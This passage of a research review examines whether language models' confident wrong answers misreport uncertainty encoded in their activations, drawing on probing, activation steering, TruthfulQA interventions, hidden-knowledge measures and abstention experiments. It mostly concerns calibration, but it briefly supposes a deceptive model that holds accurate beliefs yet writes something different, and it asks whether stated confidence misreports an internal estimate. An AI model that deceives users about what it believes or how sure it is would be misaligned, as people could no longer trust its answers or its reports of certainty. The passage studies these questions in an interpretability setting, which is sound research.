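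They then used the vector to correct the model's confidence. For each question, the accuracy probe supplied a target confidence, and they chose the steering strength that would produce it on average. The table gives the expected calibration error on mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0-fold |
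| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar summarise the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which understates the gain for Mistral and slightly overstates it for Qwen. The improved confidence estimates come from the probe, which the researchers trained on 50 marked solutions per problem. Printing the probe's estimate beside the answer should work about as well as steering the model to state it. The experiment shows that the probe is accurate and that the steering vector controls the model's stated confidence. It doesn't show that the model had already combined the same information into an estimate it could have stated.

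Like P(IK), the estimate is made before the model has produced a solution, so much of it may reflect how hard the question is rather than a judgement about an answer such as "1874".

### Errors in the prompt

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) make a related claim about arithmetic in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models problems with several steps and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong value. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five models tested, yet the models almost never hedged. When required to give a confidence score, the models used only two values and were wrong about equally often at both.

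The same probes could not predict whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This isn't surprising, since the researchers had trained them for a different task, recognising corrupted prompts. Most of the signal was also already present after the first layer, which is very early for a model to have checked the arithmetic. But probes still worked on types of error they had not seen in training, with AUROCs above 0.91, so they were not just recognising one kind of wrong number.

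Goel and colleagues don't claim that the models use this information. When they had a model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32 and 39 percent, but accuracy did not improve, so "knowing" is too strong a word for what the probe detects.

### Several measures of confidence

If a model had a single level of confidence, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this with five Qwen2.5 models. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, or for a decision to answer or pass under a scoring rule that penalised errors. The three correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set before the experiment.

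Some of the disagreement arises because the models rarely used the whole scale. They gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. But they passed on 27 percent of those questions when they had the option, so a stated confidence of 90 percent may be a poor guide to whether a model would rather not answer. Larger models may be more consistent. Gemma 3 27B's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs correlated at 0.63, although both runs used the same ten classes.

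Confidence measures can also diverge within a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received a follow-up message from the user. Tran tracked the stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True), and a probe trained on the first answers to predict correctness and not updated afterwards. The table shows the average changes.

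| User's follow-up | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.025 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell even when accuracy rose by 25 points. The probe's score rose by 0.38 on average when the model repeated a wrong answer, and by 0.64 when it switched to the right one. Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. On held-out questions, the score still rose for repeated errors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not in four other models, and Tran did not intervene on the activations. Still, the result suggests that a probe that ranks first answers well may measure something else after the user has replied,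 so its score may not reflect the model's lasting confidence in its answer.

### Whether both accounts can hold

The stored evaluation and the nearly orthogonal directions are compatible if the evaluation is only partly about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides evidence for this. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate, later step, they saw their answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and question set, the confidence class a model chose predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The calibrated output probability predicted both about equally well in most cases. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations.

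A simpler explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and that the model abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that the output probability predicts:

r = c − (a + bq).

Here c is the stated confidence, q is the calibrated output probability, and a and b are fitted constants. The remainder r still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that r is not only noise, because noise would predict neither.

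That doesn't follow if the noise also affects the decision. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right, but noise raises the model's confidence in one to 0.7 and lowers its confidence in the other to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the model gives the first answer and withholds the second. The noise then fully predicts the decision without predicting correctness. So the experiment can't distinguish noise from a separate readiness to commit. It does show that part of the stated confidence is unrelated to correctness and carries over to a later decision.

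Gemma 4 31B's activations support the same conclusion. At the line break after the answer, before the model was told that it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of up to 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as a combination of stated confidence and output probability. In this setting, the activations held little information about correctness beyond what was in the model's outputs, which is evidence against a large failure of readout. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

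Both accounts could therefore be true in a weaker form. The model may evaluate its answer and report that evaluation, as the DeepMind researchers argue, but the evaluation may leave out some of the information that predicts accuracy, as Miao and Ungar's probes suggest. The shortfall would then lie in how the model forms its evaluation, so "readout failure" would be the wrong name for it. The two papers also measured confidence at different points, one after a particular answer and the other before any attempt, so their results may not describe the same internal state.

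In the invented case, if the model's stored evaluation of "1874" was high, then "90 percent" was an accurate report of it, and the probe's 0.12 came from information that the evaluation didn't include. If the stored evaluation was low, then "90 percent" was a misreport.

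## Inference-time intervention and knowledge of the right answer

In 2023, Li and colleagues argued that language models often contain right answers that they do not give. Their evidence came from inference-time intervention, a form of steering applied to selected attention heads. If the method brings out answers that the model already had, some wrong answers would be closer to misreports than to sincere errors. The models they tested were small by current standards, but later studies of hidden knowledge still build on the idea.

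### Shifting selected attention heads

The method needs answers marked as true or false. Li and colleagues took them from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. One question is what happens if you walk under a ladder. A true answer is that nothing happens, and a false one is that you will have bad luck. Each question has an average of 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs.

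The main model, LLaMA-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The researchers gave it question-answer pairs and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict whether the answer was true, and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the most accurate, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3 percent of the time. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

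They then needed a direction in which to push each head. They tried the weight vector of the head's probe, and also the head's average output on true answers minus its average on false ones, which worked better. While the model writes, each layer's attention step becomes

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h).

Here x_l is the residual stream, P_h maps it into the smaller space of head h, Att_h brings in information from earlier tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. The intervention adds the term α σ_h θ_h, where θ_h is the head's truth direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is a strength that the researchers choose. For the other 976 heads, θ_h is zero. The model adds the same shift at every token until the answer is complete.

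Li and colleagues chose a strength of 15, and used 20 in some comparisons. If σ_h is 0.2, a strength of 15 moves the head's output by 3.0, or 15 standard deviations, along its truth direction. Ordinary outputs rarely lie more than three or four standard deviations from their average, so the method pushes these heads far outside their normal range. The effect on the whole model is milder, because the method leaves most heads unchanged. The model's average prediction penalty on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48.

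The shift is also the same for every question, so it can be written permanently into the model as a constant that each layer adds. It therefore contains no information about any particular question, and any specific fact in a steered answer must come from the model. This is the best argument that the method brings out something the model already contains.

### Gains on TruthfulQA

In TruthfulQA's generation test, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. In the multiple-choice test, a question counts as correct if the model gives the true answer the highest probability among the listed answers.

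Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on the main score. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA-7B itself. They found each direction using half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and tuned the strength separately for each direction.

| Direction of the shift | True and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
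| No shift | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 28.8% |

The random shift did almost nothing even at a strength of 20, so the effect depends on the direction of the shift and not just on disturbing the heads. Shifting along the difference of means gained 11.8 points, nearly three times as much as shifting along the probe weights. Li and colleagues infer from this that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes true answers. Sadeghi and Becker later found the same discrepancy between probing and steering.

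Prompting worked better than steering when both used the same small amount of data. With 5 percent of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent, adding example questions and answers to the prompt raised it to 49.5 percent, and doing both raised it to 51.4 percent. Prompting can thus make a model more truthful without directly changing its activations, which suggests that the model's usual answers depend a good deal on the kind of text it is continuing.

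To see whether the shift works beyond TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues applied it unchanged to three other question sets.

| Question set | LLaMA-7B | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real web searches) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

For the first two sets, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50 percent. The gains are small, but they suggest that the direction isn't limited to TruthfulQA's misconceptions. These gains are weaker evidence than those on TruthfulQA because the steered model was compared only with the unsteered one, not with a model given a random shift.

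### The gap between probing and generating

Li and colleagues motivated their method with a 40-point gap in accuracy between the probes and the model's own answers, which they interpret as the difference between the information in the middle layers and the information in the output. The figures from their main experiments, 83.3 percent for the best probe and 31.6 percent for LLaMA-7B's written answers, would make the gap about 52 points.

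However, the two percentages come from different tasks with different chance levels. The probe judges a finished answer, and 4.1 of every 7.3 answers are false, so always guessing "false" would score 56 percent. The best probe's 83.3 percent is about 62 percent of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. Writing an answer has no comparable baseline, because the model has to produce a true sentence, on questions that the designers chose because a false answer is tempting.

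A fairer comparison would have the probe and the model choose from the same list of answers. On the multiple-choice test, LLaMA-7B gave the highest probability to the true answer 25.7 percent of the time. If the probe's scores for true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and it labels 83.3 percent of answers correctly, it would pick the one true answer from a list of five about 77 percent of the time. On this rough estimate, the different chance levels don't account for the whole gap.

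The estimate assumes that the probe separates answers to the same question as well as it separates answers to different questions, which may be too generous. Many of TruthfulQA's true answers deny a premise, for example by stating that nothing in particular happens, or that there is no food all French people eat for breakfast. A probe could learn to recognise denials and do well without any information about the facts. Li and colleagues also describe splitting the question-answer pairs at random, so the probe may have trained on some answers to the questions it was tested on. And 83.3 percent is the best result out of 1,024 heads, and choosing the best slightly favours heads that scored well by chance.

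### Three explanations of the steered answers

The shift might lead the model to express knowledge it already had, as Li and colleagues suggest. It might instead make the model more cautious or less likely to repeat popular misconceptions.

The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, but at the chosen strength these replies were too rare to explain the gains, though stronger shifts produced more of them. In one run with LLaMA-7B, the share of true answers rose from 31.6 to 54.5 percent, while the share of uninformative answers rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. About 98 percent of Alpaca's answers remained informative. Caution played a larger part in Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, where uninformative answers rose from about 7 to 16 percent, judging from the main score and the share of true answers. Sometimes the shift made a model less cautious.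 When asked which company makes the objectively best razor, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" without the shift and named Gillette with it.

The answers that Li and colleagues list for LLaMA-7B test more directly whether the shift helps the model use knowledge it already has. TruthfulQA has 46 questions that describe a person, place or thing but suggest the name of a more famous one. One asks for the surname of a venture capitalist named Steve who has links to Apple and NeXT. The right answer is Jurvetson. Without the shift, the model answered "Steve Jobs". With the shift, it wrote that Steve Jobs was the co-founder of Apple and the CEO of NeXT. The judge marked this as true, presumably because the statement is true, although it doesn't answer the question.

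Across the 46 questions, the shift changed 13 answers from false to true, but none of the 13 gave the requested name. Some were true statements about the famous person or place, and others were replies such as "The answer is not known". In one case the shift changed a correct answer, "The United Arab Emirates", to the United States of America. LLaMA-7B may not have stored the names of people like Jurvetson, in which case the shift could not have brought them out. But knowledge brought out by the shift would be easiest to recognise on these questions, and there is no sign of it.

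The result was different for 22 questions about superstitions, where the shift changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. Without the shift, the model wrote that walking under a ladder brings bad luck. With the shift, it wrote that nothing happens. LLaMA-7B's training data probably included many texts that repeat this superstition and many that reject it. A shift towards texts that reject it would produce a true answer without undoing any suppression, but it would also produce false denials. With the shift, the model falsely denied that the composer Salieri was a contemporary of Mozart, and the judge marked the answer as true. Li and colleagues found that the judge slightly overestimates truthfulness.

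The multiple-choice test supports the same conclusion. If the shift let the model use its knowledge of the right answer, the right answer should become more probable than the wrong ones. The table compares the results of this test with the share of written answers that were true.

| Model and data used to find the direction | True written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 5% of questions | 31.6% to 49.1% | 25.7% to 25.9% |
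| LLaMA-7B, half of questions | 31.6% to 45.1% | 25.7% to 28.8% |
| Alpaca, half of questions | 32.7% to 66.6% | 27.8% to 31.9% |
| Vicuna, half of questions | 55.6% to 88.6% | 33.3% to 38.9% |

In the run with 5 percent of the data, the share of true written answers rose by 17.5 points and multiple-choice accuracy by 0.2 points. With more data, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points, similar to the gains on the other question sets, where the researchers also compared fixed answers. So the shift probably makes true answers slightly more probable relative to false ones in general. But most of the gain in written answers seems to come from a change in the kind of answer the model writes, probably a move away from popular misconceptions. The multiple-choice test is also an imperfect measure, because the probability of a listed sentence depends partly on its wording.

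None of these explanations concerns uncertainty. The probes learned to separate true from false answers that people had written for a benchmark, which is different from learning how sure the model was of each answer. A model can repeat a popular misconception with high probability without any estimate of doubt. The method also adds the same vector whether or not the activations contain a sign that the coming answer is wrong. Steering could therefore improve answers in the same way in a model that had no estimate of its own errors.

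### Choosing among a model's own answers

A better way to look for unexpressed answers is to use a probe to choose among answers that the model produces. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probes they had trained to detect errors to select the highest-scoring one. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, this was more accurate on trivia, mathematics and common-sense questions about pronouns than using the model's most likely answer, a random sample or the most frequent answer.

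The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly answered correctly, but it reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model favoured a wrong answer or alternated between several answers. Orgad and colleagues see a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The size of the gain in these groups is misleading, though, because the researchers sorted the questions by how the model had failed. When the model gives the same wrong answer to a question at least half the time, choosing its most frequent answer is bound to fail, and almost any other rule has room to improve on that. But the probe still had to find the right answer among many wrong ones to the same question, which a general estimate of difficulty can't do. The researchers offer the method as a way of diagnosing models, not as a fix for their errors.

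Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea into a definition of hidden knowledge. For a question q and a method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

This resembles an AUROC computed within a single question. The Volvo B58 example had six candidate answers, and two of them, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probability ordered three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

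The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who made a product, which label released a record or who wrote a book. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, so that the right and wrong examples would differ in a way the model could represent. The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output-based score, but the gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

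P(True) was always the best of the output-based scores, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama. So models could often confirm an answer they were unlikely to write. Knowledge that appears when someone asks "is this answer true?" isn't strictly hidden, though it doesn't help a user who only asks the original question.

For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. This is the most striking evidence that a model can contain an answer it doesn't give. The practical benefit was small. The table shows the three models' average accuracy for different ways of choosing an answer.

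| Choice of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The samples contained a right answer for 44 percent of the questions, but the probe picked a right answer for only about half of those. It did much better when the researchers added the true answer to the list. The model's activations helped to recognise the added answers, but the model almost never produced them. A misreport, as defined here, requires that the model could have expressed the estimate it departed from, and it is doubtful that an answer absent from 1,000 samples meets this condition.

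The probe may also have learned general facts about each type of question, such as which record labels are common. That could help it rank answers even when the model has no information about the particular record. A useful test would be to see how the probe ranks a plausible wrong name that the model never sampled. If it ranked such names highly too, part of the 9 percent would be an artefact.

When larger models fail to state a fact, they seem more likely to have it encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) covers 13 models. It classes 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts as encoded in models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but these models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts directly. When they reasoned before answering, the failure rate fell to 11 or 12 percent. Among smaller models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to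 23 percent at 27 billion, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

This makes it more plausible that a large model contains the correct fact even when it answers wrongly. But needing several steps of reasoning to reach a fact is different from having it available and stating something else. The model that answered "1874" might produce the correct year after more reasoning, even if it had no estimate of that year when it first answered.

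### Answers that are already in the prompt

It is hard to establish what a model knows about the world. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the answer in the prompt. Their prompts assign the value "apple" to one key, add filler text, assign "banana" to a second key, add more filler and then ask for the value of the first key. About 50 words are possible answers. They call it a procedural hallucination when a model gives the wrong value even though the prompt determines the right one.

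With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 20 percent of these questions right. When it chose a wrong value, a probe on the last layer's activation recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. With 512 tokens, the model got none right, and the probe recovered the right value 39 percent of the time. On a harder task, in which one key receives several values and the model has to give the first, the probe recovered the right value 35 percent of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 12 percent with 512.

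The unembedding computes the token scores from this same last-layer activation, and it ranked the wrong value first. Information about the right value was present at the final step but did not determine the answer, and a gap in the model's knowledge cannot explain this. However, the researchers had trained the probe on this kind of failure, so its success shows that the right value was recoverable but does not show that any part of the model had identified it as right.

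Karim and colleagues also nearly eliminated the errors by repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this took Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. The result shows that the failures depend on distance, but it is weaker evidence that the model had the value and failed to use it, because repeating the value adds information to the activations. In patching experiments, late attention layers tended to restore the right value and late perceptrons tended to corrupt it. The main tasks are synthetic, and the researchers leave open whether the same mechanism explains errors in ordinary documents.

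Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested how Minerva-7B, an instruction-tuned model trained mainly on Italian and English text, responds to prompts that contradict what it has learned. They wrote questions containing a falsehood about each of 25 facts. When the question merely assumed the falsehood, as in asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has, the model accepted 18 of the 25. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made only one to four errors, depending on the wording.

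So the model could state most of the right facts when a question called for them. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than a probe's score, because the model stated the facts in its own output. It is less clear that the model misreported anything when it accepted the assumption. The question didn't ask for the capital of France, and the model may have processed it without checking its premise.

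Davide and Collovà also used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. In 25 of the model's 29 errors, the right name was among the lens's top ten tokens in the late layers. They then removed the direction for the false name from those layers. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the false name's direction makes that name harder to produce, and the right name is often the next candidate. The result shows that the model had the right name available, but not that it had an estimate that the false one was wrong.

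A linear probe told true premises from false ones with 77 percent accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction corrected no answers and changed only three. The researchers present this as evidence that a model need not use what a probe decodes. But they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61 percent accurate, so the experiment does not test the layer where the probe worked best. The sample is also small, and 18 of the 25 answers came from a single way of phrasing the falsehood.

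### Steering towards truth on factual questions

A truth direction would be more useful if it could bring out right answers to ordinary factual questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first trained probes to find which truth directions models contain. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but it did little better than guessing on cases where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the sets together worked on all of them, so the model has a general truth direction as well as more specific ones.

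Their results also bear on the dispute about nearly orthogonal probes. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights only moderately predicted whether one probe would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version of the cosine that accounts for the variances and covariances of the activations, as the earlier formula for correlated probe scores does, predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

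Ying and colleagues then steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA. They paired each right answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer).

Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised D by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though that direction was useful for detecting falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with whether the model is agreeing with a user, which doesn't matter on SimpleQA.

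A change of 0.05 is very small. If the wrong answer is twice as probable as the right one, D is −0.69, and adding 0.05 leaves it at −0.64. Steering had almost no effect on the tenth of questions where the model gave the right answer the least relative support, which included those where it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions helped most where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. There they raised D by about 0.10, by making the wrong answer less probable rather than the right one more probable. Ying and colleagues conclude that these interventions adjust confidence but don't reliably change answers.

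The wrong answers in this test came from other questions, so they are usually easier to reject than the mistakes a model makes itself. A model that ranks even one of these above the right answer probably contains little information about the right answer for steering to use. It is also possible that the model has the information and steering fails to make it affect the answer, and the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations. Under either one, if a model gives the true birth year of an obscure person a lower probability than "1874", steering of this kind would be unlikely to change the year it prints.

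## The argument that confident errors misreport uncertainty, premise by premise

Steering may not bring out the true birth year, but a model doesn't need the true year to admit that "1874" is a guess. The argument that confident errors misreport uncertainty is about this missing admission. It has five premises:

1. The model's activations contain information that "1874" is doubtful.
2. That information amounts to the model's own estimate.
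3. The estimate is available to the process that writes the answer.
4. A flat answer expresses high confidence.
5. The mismatch comes from something other than an inability to express the estimate.

If all five premises are true, the model had an estimate, could have expressed it, and gave an answer that doesn't match it, which makes the answer a misreport. Most probing experiments bear only on the first premise.

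### Information that the answer is doubtful

Researchers can predict many of a model's errors from its activations, so this premise has the best support of the five. But an AUROC describes a whole set of answers, and the premise is about a single one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well various confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Most AUROCs on realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 means that about one wrong answer in eight looks more trustworthy than the median right answer. Semantic entropy detects no uncertainty in those errors that the model could be misreporting.

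Yona and colleagues also simulated a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5 percent are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At 0.85, it withholds about 28 percent, and that share falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more. They suspect that the information needed to recognise an error is often missing even from the activations, and call the resulting confident errors "honest mistakes".

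A defender of the premise could reply that better probes may find information that current ones miss. Yona and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that models represent truth in one consistent way for every obscure fact. Either way, the premise holds for only some errors. It holds for "1874" if the researchers trained their probe on similar questions, because the probe's record on those questions is then some reason to trust its 0.12.

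### Whether the information is the model's own estimate

The probe's 0.12 is an estimate, but the probe may have produced it from information the model never combined. Whether the model has its own estimate depends on what counts as having one, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Representationalists think of a belief as a stored internal state, while dispositionalists think of it as a pattern in how someone behaves and would behave.

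In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein look for a stored state, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. An experimenter can learn which of two claims a person finds more likely by offering a dollar if one is true or a dollar if the other is, and seeing which offer the person takes. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care, but researchers can read and change every number inside it. The table applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements to doubt about "1874".

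| Requirement | What it demands | Applied to "1874" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Wrong years mostly get low scores |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and probability and survives rewording | "Born in 1874" and "turned 26 in 1900" get the same score |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works across subjects | The same probe works on birth years and record labels |
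| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its output | Removing the doubt makes the model answer more readily |

Each requirement comes in degrees, and none is enough on its own. A probe could be accurate on a list of settled facts by detecting which claims are easy to verify online. Coherence alone failed to pick out truth in contrast-consistent search. Uniformity is required partly because a state that researchers had to find again for every subject would be of little use to them.

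Use is the hardest requirement to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for the claim that umbrellas keep people dry towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it probably used that belief. But this prediction depends on the model trying to help. A deceptive model would also benefit from accurate beliefs, but it would write something different.

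By these standards, the probe's 0.12 is only partly like a belief. Correctness probes are fairly accurate on the task they were trained on but much less accurate on others. Models use some signals of doubt when they abstain or state a confidence, but these may not be the signals that the best probes detect. Coherence also seems to vary by subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's belief in a statement persists across its other beliefs, in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical indications. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept some incoherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

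A dispositionalist doesn't need to find the estimate inside the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a related idea. They gave models 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease or accept a bet. They then checked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the responses. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they assumed that

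logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and fitted the constants α and β. Suppose α is 0 and β is 3, and the model can accept a bet on "1874" that is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one in three. A model with z = 0.12 would accept it about 2 percent of the time, and one with z = 0.90 almost always.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some responses predicted the others well, with scores of 0.80 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. Less capable models did much worse. This is the best support for the claim that some models have estimates of their own. However, the cases concerned patients, a party game with hidden roles and the results of social science experiments, so they mostly tested judgement rather than recall of obscure facts. The method could also miss consistent exaggeration, because Smolin and Wilder use the probabilities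 a model states to set the scale of z. If a model always overstated its confidence, z would be too high, and the constants fitted to its decisions could compensate for the error.

The two accounts can disagree about "1874". Suppose the doubt that a probe reads slightly lowers the output probability of "1874" but has no other effect. The model gives a confidence of 90 percent, bets accordingly and never declines to answer. On the behavioural account, it is confident, and the 0.12 describes only its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein could say that it has a weak form of doubt, because the doubt has some effect on its output.

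A model's behaviour may also fail to fit any single estimate. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that as a model read or discussed more material, either its stated beliefs or its actions could change without a matching change in the other. On the behavioural account, such a model may have no definite estimate to misreport.

### Whether the estimate reaches the answer

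An uncertainty estimate supports the argument only if the process that writes the answer can use it. The abstention experiments suggest that it can, since a model's confidence affects whether it answers. Even if the model evaluates "1874" only after writing it, it could still add "though I'm not certain".

Yona and colleagues argue that models could in principle always express their uncertainty. They define a model's intrinsic uncertainty as the chance that it would give a conflicting answer if asked again. This chance depends only on the model, so a model could learn to report it without being able to tell which answers are true. But although researchers can calculate this chance by running the model many times, it need not be present in any single run.

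Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps to separate these cases, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with a statement that abstaining would earn half credit. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows average scores, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This scoring creates the same incentives as half credit for abstaining.

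| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Consistency check, no rule | Consistency check, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, which means the additional abstentions replaced more wrong answers than right ones. The weights had not changed, so the models could already use some information about their likely errors but didn't by default. This is good evidence for the premise. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, though, comparing two answers helped considerably more than stating the rule, so some of their uncertainty apparently showed up only across separate runs.

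The uncertainty that the models did use was also too low. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The experiment also does not show why the models abstained. A model that declined questions about obscure people would also raise its score, without estimating how likely its specific answer was to be correct.

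Rewording the question is another way to look for information that a model has but doesn't use. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly on at least one rewording that adds no hints, and a confabulation if the model answers wrongly on every version without expressing uncertainty. However, a model can get one rewording right by guessing. If it guessed independently on ten rewordings of a question with four options, it would be right at least once 94 percent of the time. With eighty plausible birth years, it would be right at least once only 12 percent of the time, so a correct answer would be stronger evidence that the model has the information.

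Answering a reworded question correctly also shows only that the model can produce the right answer, which doesn't mean it had any doubt about the wrong one. For the argument about misreporting, a better test would be whether rewording the question leads the model to express doubt about "1874".

### What a flat answer asserts

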